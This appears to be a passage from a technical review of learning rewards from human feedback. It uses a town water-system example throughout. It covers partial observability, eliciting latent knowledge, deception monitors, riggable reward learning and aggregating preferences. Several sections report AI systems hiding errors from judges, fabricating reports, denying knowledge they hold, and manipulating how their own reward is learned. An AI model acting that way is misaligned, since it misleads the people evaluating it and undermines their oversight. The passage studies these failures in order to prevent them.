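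Suppose the town logs "main repaired" whether the crew replaced the cracked pipe or only wrapped it, and the judge thinks the two equally likely. The entry is worth 5 to her whether she values a replacement at 10 and a wrapping at 0, or the reverse. She would answer every comparison the same way in both cases, so the system cannot tell from her feedback which values she holds. If she prefers replacement and the system settles on the reverse, it would have crews wrap every pipe and lose 10 on each repair.

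The two pairs differ by (10, −10), and this difference averages to zero under her belief. The set of all differences that average to zero for every log is the *kernel* of B, written ker B. Some of them are impossible, because a return has to be the discounted sum of rewards for the states in a run. If Γ is the rule that turns a reward function into returns, then im Γ, its *image*, is the set of all returns that some reward function can produce. The theorem says that even unlimited comparisons, with the judge's belief and choice formula known exactly, fix the return only up to

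an added constant + any element of ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues call the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but the ambiguity can change it completely.

The CUDA example contains an ambiguity like the one in the town. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the judge's feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with hidden errors, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, fits that feedback perfectly. Training on it would teach the agent to hide errors, even though the designer had modelled the judge's belief correctly.

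In the NumPy example, the requirement that returns come from rewards removes the ambiguity. The judge confuses only two runs, silent success and stopping after Python. She reads the logs of the other runs correctly, and the rewards in those runs determine the value of stopping. If stopping is worth 0, and she values a silent log at 4.5 while giving success a probability of 90 per cent, then a silent success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

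The town could remove its own ambiguity with a more informative log. Suppose the log names the crew, and the judge knows that the north crew replaces the pipe in eight repairs out of ten and the south crew in five. Compared with a day without repairs, she values the north crew's entry at 8 and the south crew's at 5. If a replacement is worth a and a wrapping b, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 8

0.5a + 0.5b = 5

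so a = 10 and b = 0. She still cannot tell what happened in any single repair. The calculation works because the two entries give her different beliefs, and it assumes that she doesn't care which crew did the work.

### A test with a simulated judge

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the four cases in the tables above. They simulated a judge, gave the program her belief, and fitted rewards to her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, while the version that used her belief found it in three. That version failed in setting 1 of the CUDA example because of the ambiguity. Setting 2 has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck, so their theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

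The test shows that the correction can work when the designer already knows the judge's belief, but it involved no people and no noise. For a real judge, B would need a probability for every combination of run and log, and these probabilities differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment.

People also have beliefs about what the agent will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a judge who prefers a path because she wrongly expects the trained agent to act optimally along it. In the paper's human study, priming people's beliefs about what the agent could do was enough to change their preferences by a statistically significant amount. A designer who modelled only the judge's beliefs about the past would misread such preferences.

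Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return, but their bound multiplies the belief error by a factor that depends on B. In the NumPy example, a judge who gives silent success a probability of 10 per cent values a silent log at 0.5. A designer who assumed 5 per cent would conclude that a success is worth 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, twice its real value. If there is ambiguity, some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF would choose.

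### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré try to make the judge's belief easier to describe. In their version she thinks in *features*, which are high-level properties of a run such as "the code contains a vulnerability". The list λ(s) gives the strength of each feature that is truly present in run s, and ε(o) gives the strengths that she believes are present when she sees o. If R lists how much she values each feature, then

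True return: G(s) = Σ λ(s) · R, summed over features

Value to the judge: Σ ε(o) · R, summed over features

This also covers mistakes people make even when they can observe everything. For example, a judge may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

When the designer knows how the judge perceives features, a little feedback can go a long way. In one of their examples, a child called Alice cares about four features of a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She scores four stories:

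| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four numbers predict her score for any other story whose features the designer knows.

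In another example, a programmer reviews four pieces of code. Only one has a vulnerability, and she misses it, so she believes that none of them is vulnerable. Her scores therefore don't depend on how she values vulnerabilities, and a reward for creating them fits the scores as well as a penalty. If she also scores a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she notices, the designer can determine which is right, even though she still misses the first vulnerability, but only if the designer knows which vulnerabilities she notices.

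Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete if the true feature list of every possible run is a weighted sum of the lists the judge believes she has seen.

Nobody can write down a real person's full list of features, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different model would work. One model *covers* another if, for every set of values that the second allows, the first has values that give the same return for every run and the same feedback for every observation. If a model is complete and covers the judge's true belief model, any values in it that reproduce her feedback give the true return, so the designer doesn't need to learn the judge's features.

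A larger model is more likely to cover the judge's, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. If the larger model has 10,000 features that vary independently across runs, and the designer knows nothing else about the judge's values, the judge must score at least 10,000 observations to remove the ambiguity. Prior knowledge reduces this number. For example, if the designer already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, Alice could skip story 3.

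Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build the covering model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Sparse autoencoders provide some support for this, because they translate a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise, using the kind of linear map that covering needs. Li and colleagues object that earlier belief models have to be specified by hand, which is impractical for open-ended language tasks. A pretrained model might avoid that work, but the result has to represent the judge's mistakes as well as her concepts, so it must predict when she will miss a vulnerability.

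### Asking the system what it knows

The designer could try to tell the judge what she doesn't know, instead of modelling it. The water system may have inferred from the behaviour of its pumps that a main is leaking, although the engineer's log has no record of the leak. If the engineer could ask the system about the main and get a true answer, her feedback would be closer to that of someone who saw everything. The problem of getting such answers is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, after a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

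Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, explain the main difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of reporter that training might produce. A *direct translator* reports what the system internally represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to her. The designer wants a direct translator, but the training data may not favour it.

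Suppose the town trains a reporter on 500 questions of the form "is the water at this tap safe?", and the engineer can answer every one correctly from her sensors. An ideal direct translator and a human simulator both score 500. The town then adds 20 taps where the laboratory has found lead that the sensors missed. The direct translator now scores 520, while the human simulator still scores 500. But a reporter that simulates an engineer with access to the laboratory's results also scores 520. It gives wrong answers only about taps that nobody has tested, which are the ones the town needs to ask about.

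There is good evidence that language models contain knowledge they don't express. Harris and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's output was misleading. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes experiments with "quirky" models, in which simple linear probes recovered correct answers from the models' internal activity even though their outputs were wrong.

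Recent methods differ mainly in how they access this knowledge. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report on it, and compares this with earlier methods that train a separate decoder to interpret the model's activity. *MechELK* (2026) locates features that seem to carry the knowledge and checks whether they affect the output before trying to extract the knowledge. The check reduced false positives by 34 per cent compared with direct probing.

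Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a particular fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An auditing model then had to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of an answer and letting the trained model continue it. The continuation revealed the secret, with no need to look inside the model.

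Harris and colleagues change the training by attaching to each example a description of how reliable its feedback is. They then use the model with a description of a more reliable evaluator than any in training. In one test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct, but the reward also favoured agreeing with wrong answers. With accurate descriptions, the model agreed with wrong answers 22 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without them. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the model kept its original tendency to agree.

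Researchers have to score these methods on facts they already know, such as a sum or a secret they planted. That is reasonable for a first test, but it doesn't rule out the reporter that simulates a well-informed engineer. A method that works on planted secrets may fail on a fact that no person could check. Lang and colleagues called ELK unsolved in 2024, and the newer work doesn't overturn that. They also point out that ELK replaces one translation problem with another, since someone must turn the model's concepts into human ones.

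A trained model's honesty can also depend on what it expects the evaluator to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about a grader. Some believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. Early in reinforcement learning, these beliefs had little effect on how often the model fabricated reports or broke an explicit promise, but later they had a large effect on both. If this holds more widely, asking a model questions will work worst when it expects a convenient answer to score better than a true one.

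Li and colleagues propose a more direct remedy for cases where a complete record of the run exists but the judge lacks time to read it. A second model, the monitor, reads the record and points out deception, and a fixed verifier checks each claim. The verifier's score is +c when the monitor exposes real deception, 0 when it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. The agent receives the judge's reward minus λ times this score. With a perfect verifier, both models behave honestly in equilibrium as long as the expected penalty for every dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from the judge's errors. An imperfect verifier also works if, for every possible run and claim, its expected score differs from the perfect verifier's by less than c/2, and the penalties remain large enough.

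In setting 1 of the CUDA example, the agent gains 1.5 from the judge's overestimates by hiding errors. If the agent hides a failure in half of the runs, and the verifier confirms deception only in those runs, a penalty λc of more than 3 per hidden failure satisfies the condition. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report that their method mitigated deception 26 per cent better than the strongest alternative on a role-playing task. But the monitor can only find what is in the record, such as a hidden error message. It could not find lead in a pipe that no instrument has measured.

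### Learning that the system can influence

The methods above treat the judge's values as fixed. If a system keeps learning its reward while it acts, its actions can change what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1.

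| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Name for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not what they will say | None: either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | The odds stay even, but the answer may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks its own reward function | Riggable |

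A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the probability of each reward function depends only on facts about the environment. It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning and whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its reward so that it is rewarded for losing. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

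Riggable processes are worse. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which an agent following the best policy knowingly accepts less reward according to all of them.

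Their remedy is the counterfactual design that Everitt and colleagues describe, which uses the reward people would have given under some fixed policy. They compared it with an ordinary learner in a small grid that has money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The fixed policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
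|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same but unknown | Asks the father, then acts on the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict that it should become a doctor. But until someone tells it so, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so it values the money at half of 10.

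The town could create a riggable process without noticing. Suppose the system surveys residents to decide whether to count lead in its objective, and follows the majority. Of the 600 households in old houses, 80 per cent want it to count lead, as do 20 per cent of the 400 in new houses, so 560 households are in favour and 440 against. If the system chooses whom to ask, it can survey only the new houses, find a large majority against, and keep the easier objective, which leaves out lead.

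Drawing the sample by lottery before the system starts would prevent this, though the system could still sway the answers by sending reassuring leaflets. Using the answers residents would have given without the system would remove the leaflets' influence too, but it would also ignore residents who changed their minds because the system showed them good evidence about lead. Armstrong and colleagues accept this conflict. They expect almost any process that people can modify while the system is running to be riggable, while an uninfluenceable process requires the designer to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

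## Inferring many people's welfare from a sample of choices

Different judges want different things, even when each knows exactly what a policy would do for her. An objective that covers everyone can be written in many ways. Suppose the town's objective is the average utility of its households, and the system has to learn it from some residents' comparisons.

The town can afford one of two plans. Plan A softens the water, and the 600 households in the valley prefer it by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Plan B buys a pump for the 400 households on the hill, whose taps run dry for much of the day. These households prefer Plan B by 1. Plan B is better on average by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 per household, although most households prefer Plan A.

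A system that learns from comparisons can get this wrong because its sample includes too few hill households, because the answers don't record how much each household cares, or because it pools the answers as if one person had given them all.

### Why noisy choices reveal strength of preference

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a household picks A with probability σ(β × its preference for A). This gives the following shares when every household answers once:

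| β | Valley households choosing A | Hill households choosing A | All households choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0% | 53% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 60% |

At β = 10, valley households are close enough to indifferent that about one in four picks B, while hill households almost never pick A, so B gets a majority. At β = 100, each household reliably picks the plan it prefers, so a preference of 0.1 counts as much as a preference of 1. The majority switches from B to A at a β of about 16.

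When β is small, a preference of strength d moves the probability of a choice away from one half by about βd/4. The pooled share then moves in proportion to the average preference, which is what the town wants to know. At larger values of βd the curve flattens, so a stronger preference barely changes the answers.

But each noisy answer is less informative. At β = 10, the town needs about 590 independent answers for 44 per cent to be three standard errors below one half. At β = 0.1, about 49.2 per cent would choose A, and the town would need about 31,000 answers.

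### People who never answer

Suppose valley households are twice as likely as other households to return the survey. They then make up 75 per cent of respondents, and at β = 10 about 55 per cent of the answers favour A instead of 44 per cent. A larger survey with the same response rates would only make the town more confident in the wrong plan.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Its developers ask customers if they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the money. A representative sample might not fix the problem, since most students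 could still slightly prefer other advice.

### Pooled learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. A student's income is hidden context for the chatbot, and so is the side of town a household lives on if the survey is anonymous. The term also covers a rater's mood and which of two sets of instructions she was following.

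Their main theorem describes the reward that ordinary preference learning produces from such data. For each option a, define

BC(a) = the average, over the options b that a is compared with, of the probability that a is preferred to b

This is the *Borda count*, up to a change of scale, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The theorem is that the fitted reward ranks options in the same order as their Borda counts if comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each option any value.

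Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the reward r satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = BC(a)

The left side increases with r(a), so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. The proof does not assume that any single reward explains the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this order matches the order of average utilities when people's departures from the average are independent across options, follow the same distribution for each option and are reasonably well behaved. In the town, the distributions differ because households disagree much more about the pump than about softer water. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. For example, if 60 per cent of households preferred A by 1 and 40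 per cent preferred B by 0.1, A would be better by 0.56 on average, but at β = 100 it would win the same 60 per cent of comparisons as it does now.

The Borda count also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose choices are sharp and the town adds plan C, a slightly noisier version of the pump that everybody likes a little less than B.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
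|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plan B now ranks first, although no household has changed its preference between A and B and a majority still prefers A to either pump. This happens to be the better outcome for the town, but adding a slightly worse copy of the water softener would have helped A in the same way. Halpern and colleagues think this matters for language models, whose sampled answers often include many paraphrases of one idea. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but the designer still has to decide what counts as close.

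Residents can also exploit the rule by lying. If valley households claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and C's rises only to 50, so A wins. *Random dictatorship*, in which the town draws one household by lot and adopts its favourite plan, removes this temptation because a household's answer matters only if that household is drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. However, random dictatorship would choose the pump only 40 per cent of the time.

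### Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF puts every option on a single scale, which is impossible to do faithfully when majorities run in a circle. If a third of people rank three options x, y, z, a third y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z and two thirds prefer z to x. *Nash learning from human feedback*, or NLHF, dispenses with the scale. The designer first trains a model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

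choose π to maximise the minimum, over rival policies π′, of P(an answer from π is preferred to one from π′)

The two players in this game have the same choices, so the best policy wins at least half the time against any rival, counting ties as half. In the circular example, that policy picks each option a third of the time. When one option beats every other by a majority, NLHF always picks that option.

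*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on a summarisation task, people's modelled preferences favoured an NLHF policy over an RLHF one in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. The drawback it gives is that training has to solve a game instead of a simpler minimisation. NLHF is designed to maximise something close to this win rate, so the result is weak evidence about average utility. In the town, NLHF picks B at β = 10 but A at β = 100.

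### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. They define *distortion* as

(the highest average utility that any permitted policy achieves) / (the average utility of the policy that the method learns)

and take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β.

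Their results cover training with no restriction on the policy and training where the policy must stay within a set distance of a reference policy, usually the language model before this stage of training.

| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy kept near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | At least (1 − o(1))β and at most of order β² | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

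Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as β grows. Direct preference optimisation shares RLHF's results because the two are equivalent in this analysis. The exact figure for NLHF is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 5 at β = 10 and 50 at β = 100. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee anything better if each person answers only one comparison.

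A small example with β = 10 and many options shows why. About 4.8 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The few strong preferences for the special option exactly balance the many weak ones against it, so every comparison between two options splits 50–50. The special option has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other, but the data can't be used to tell which option it is.

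The proof that NLHF does no worse than this fits the curve σ between two straight lines. One has the curve's slope at zero, L = 1/4, and the other has its average slope up to β, ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two policies x and y, with average utilities U(x) and U(y), this gives

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y))

Let x be the NLHF policy and y the best policy. Since x beats y at least half the time, the left side is not negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most L/ℓ, the value given above. RLHF compares its choice with the best option only indirectly, through the other options in the data, so the proof must use the straight-line bound twice, and the guarantee becomes (L/ℓ)². At β = 10, that is 25 instead of 5.

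The exponential result comes from comparing options with one the policy can almost never choose. Suppose a region of 10,000 households asks people about a reservoir that it almost certainly can't build. All but two households value the reservoir at 1, softer water at 0.1 and a fountain at 0. The other two value only the fountain, at 1. At β = 10, softer water beats the reservoir in about 2.2 comparisons out of 10,000, and the fountain beats it in about 2.5 because the two households that value the fountain always choose it. If nearly all comparisons involve the reservoir, RLHF gives the fountain a higher reward than softer water. A policy that can choose only between those two then builds the fountain, and the average utility is 0.0002 instead of 0.1, which is 500 times lower.

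This happens only if the survey compares softer water with the reservoir, and the fountain with the reservoir, each more than 20,000 times as often as it compares softer water with the fountain. A sensible survey is very unlikely to do that. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this kind of mismatch. In a representative setting, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards grows as βB, ignoring logarithms, where B limits how far, on a logarithmic scale, the frequencies of options in the comparisons differ from their frequencies under the reference policy. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. A designer who collects comparisons of answers from the model about to be trained therefore has much less to fear from RLHF than the 2025 table suggests.

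### How far to trust the ratio

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where utility is zero. If valley households value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and hill households value A at 0 and B at 1, the average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B, and choosing A has a ratio of 6.7. If valley households value A at 1 and B at 0.9, the averages are 0.60 and 0.94, and the ratio is only 1.6. In both cases every household gives the same answers and the town loses 0.34 per household by choosing A, so the difference is more useful than the ratio for a real decision.

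Using a single β for everyone is a stronger assumption than it looks. If hill households fill in the survey hastily, with β = 1, while valley households answer with β = 10, then A wins about 55 per cent of comparisons. A hasty answer from someone who cares a great deal looks the same as a careful answer from someone who hardly cares. The theory also treats one prompt at a time, so it does not cover the errors a reward model makes when it generalises to new prompts. Halpern and colleagues report that when the reward model can represent only some reward functions, it may rank a pair of answers against the unanimous view of the people who compared them.

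### Better samples and richer answers

The town can correct for the unequal response rates with a *stratified sample*. It surveys the valley and the hill separately and weights their answers by their true shares of the population, 60 and 40 per cent. At β = 10, 300 valley answers and 100 hill answers then give an estimate of 44 per cent for A, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of 400. The weighting can't correct for unequal response rates within a group. If the hill households with their own storage tanks are the ones with time for surveys, the town will still underestimate the need for a pump.

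Knowing who answered also helps with pooling. At β = 20, the pooled survey favours A. But if the town fits the two groups separately, the valley's 88 per cent support for A implies a preference for A of 0.1. All 400 hill households choose B, so their chance of choosing A is probably below 0.75 per cent, which implies a preference for B of at least 0.24. Even at that minimum, B's total gain is 96, compared with 60 for A. At β = 100, both groups are practically unanimous, so this method no longer works.

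Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use group membership to give different people different answers. Their algorithm keeps one recommended mix of answers for each group, and the groups may overlap. A user receives a weighted blend of her groups' mixes, and each comparison she makes updates all of those mixes. With enough data, the algorithm achieves NLHF's optimal distortion in every group at once, and a distortion near 1 in any group whose members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. The error is larger for smaller groups. For a group with 5 per cent of the respondents, it is about 4.5 times as large as for the whole population.

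They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. NLHF did worse than serving a coffee at random, which scored 1.12, because it raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. The result for their method is encouraging because the simulated choices had no noise, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover. But they chose the groups by judgement after seeing part of the data, and a town with one budget can't give each household its own plan.

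Asking people for ratings instead of comparisons measures strength of preference directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to ratings by least squares recovers the average utility, even with hidden context. But the ratings have to be honest. If every valley household rates its preference for A as 1 instead of 0.1, A wins by 600 to 400. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

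Some other signals are harder to exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which the time a person takes to choose carries information about how strongly she feels. They also report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population. With one comparison per person, a population that is entirely indifferent and one evenly split between strong opposing views both produce a 50–50 result. If each person answers the same question twice, independently, the indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and the others almost never do. In practice people remember their first answer, so a survey would need two related questions instead.

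When nobody recorded who made each choice or why, a designer can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of values to each answer instead of a single number, then calculate the share of the variation in value that the answer explains. The share was 0.89 for ratings of helpfulness and 0.77 for ratings of harmlessness, but 0.53 when they mixed the two sets without labels.

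### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All of this assumes that a gain of 0.1 means the same thing in the valley as on the hill. Many economists have denied that such comparisons between people can be true or false. Choices depend only on β multiplied by utility, so if hill households' real preference were 0.1 and they answered ten times as consistently, they would give the same answers. Plan A would then have the higher average gain, 0.06 compared with 0.04. Oesterheld set the same problem aside in his formula for preference satisfaction.

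One response is to put everyone on the same scale, with 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst. This treats people equally in a sense, but with only two plans on the list, every household's preference has a strength of exactly 1, and A wins by 600 to 400. The rule removes the information the town wanted, which is how strongly each household prefers one plan to the other. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which allows a household to be nearly indifferent between the options, but someone still has to define what 0 and 1 mean.

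If the town uses money as the common unit and asks what each household would pay for its preferred plan, a poor household without running water may offer less than a rich one that dislikes limescale.

A better reply is that the decision often doesn't need an exact scale. Plan B is still better unless a hill household's gain from the pump is worth less than 0.15 on the valley's scale, which is one and a half times what a valley household gains from softer water. It is very hard to believe that regaining running water is worth so little, and people make rougher comparisons than this whenever they decide who needs help first. The objection would be much stronger if the threshold were 0.9.

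The town also can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare households' gains. Following the majority still compares them, because it treats every household's preference as equally strong, which is implausible here. If the town adopted only plans that nobody opposes, it would build neither the softener nor the pump.

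## Choosing what to measure and how to weight it

Residents want safe water mainly because they don't want to fall ill. But clinic records show illness weeks late and are expensive to collect, so illness can't serve as a daily reward. The designer has to measure other quantities instead and decide how much each should count.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure. The designer first reduces the stated aims to a few fundamental objectives and finds measurable variables for them, then selects a cheap set of those variables, and finally fits weights by asking a person to compare outcomes. Shi and Knox prove that their selection method finds the cheapest set, and they take a bound on the number of questions from earlier mathematics. They report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that following the procedure leads to better rewards.

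### From stated aims to measurable variables

The designer lists every aim and asks why each one matters, then asks the same of each answer until the answers give no new aims. In Shi and Knox's example of a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, while "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. In the town, "keep the pressure up" and "add enough chlorine" both serve the aim of "no contaminated water", which in turn serves "nobody falls ill".

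Each fundamental objective then needs one or more measurable *outcome variables*. For the car, these include trip time in seconds and a passenger's satisfaction score. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. The aim can easily change at this step. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian may record a higher peak than one that hits him.

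If an objective has no measure, Shi and Knox recommend splitting it into more concrete parts. If a measure isn't available during training, they would use one of its causes instead. If a system could game a measure, they would add others, so that gaming all of them at once would require nearly doing the job. This helps only when the measures have different weaknesses, since even fifty chlorine sensors can't detect lead in water.

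### Covering an outcome with its causes

The resulting list is usually too long to measure in full. Shi and Knox draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a cost for each variable. The graph can't contain loops, so if two variables affect each other, the designer keeps only the arrow from the one that is measurable first. The designer also marks the outcomes that the reward must account for. A selection S *covers* a variable v if

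v is in S, or v has at least one listed cause and S covers all of its causes

In the town, pressure and chlorine dosing affect contamination at the tap, which affects illness. The reward must account for illness. Measuring illness directly costs 20, while measuring contamination covers it for 8. Measuring both pressure (cost 1) and dosing (cost 2) covers contamination, and therefore illness, for a total of 3. Measuring pressure alone is not enough, because dosing also affects contamination.

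Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers the required outcomes exactly when it includes a variable on every path from a variable with no listed causes to a required outcome. If some path contained no selected variable, the selection would not cover the path's first variable, so it would not cover the next one either, and so on down to the outcome.

This makes the search a standard *minimum cut* problem. Each variable is like a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and water flows through the pipes from causes to outcomes. The cheapest cover is the cheapest set of pipes to close so that no water reaches an outcome. To put the capacities on variables instead of arrows, Shi and Knox split each variable into an entrance and an exit, and give the original arrows unlimited capacity. A classic theorem states that the cost of the cheapest cut equals the largest possible flow, which computers can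 find in polynomial time. Here, 1 unit can flow through pressure and 2 through dosing, so no cover costs less than 3.

Now suppose that many households keep water in rooftop tanks where bacteria grow. The tanks are another cause of contamination at the tap, so pressure and dosing no longer cover illness. If inspecting the tanks costs 12, measuring all three causes costs 15, and the cheapest cover is contamination alone, at 8. But if the designer leaves the tanks out of the graph, the algorithm still recommends measuring pressure and dosing. Its proof of optimality applies only to that graph. Shi and Knox assume that the designer can determine the causal relationships, but doing so is the hardest part of the problem.

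Even a complete graph doesn't show how the causes combine. Suppose the chance of contamination is 1 per cent when only one of pressure and dosing is low, and 30 per cent when both are. A reward that subtracts the same amount for each low reading would treat two low readings as only twice as bad as one. The designer could add a term for both being low, but would have to know it was needed. The reward also can't simply increase with the chlorine dose, since too much chlorine is harmful as well as too little.

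### Fitting the weights with questions

Shi and Knox combine the chosen variables in a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Only the proportions between the weights matter. To find them, a program shows a person two hypothetical outcomes and records which she prefers. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The program constructs each pair of outcomes so that the plane passes near the centre of the region of remaining weights, so either answer removes a large part of that region. It can always do this because it generates the outcomes instead of taking them from recorded runs.

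With two variables, there is only one ratio to find. Suppose the town wants to know how many household-days of discoloured water are as bad as one household-day of unsafe water, and the answer lies between 0 and 100. The program first asks an engineer whether she would rather have one more unsafe household-day or 50 more discoloured ones. If she chooses the unsafe day, the ratio is below 50, and the program next asks about 25. Seven answers narrow the range to a width of less than 1.

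With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε

Here R is the size of the initial region of possible weights, and ε is the error the designer will accept. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, n log κ is about 25 for three weights and 100 for ten. The bound omits a constant factor, so these numbers measure how the work grows, not how long the survey would be. Shi and Knox take the bound from existing cutting-plane methods, which search for a point by repeatedly cutting away part of a region.

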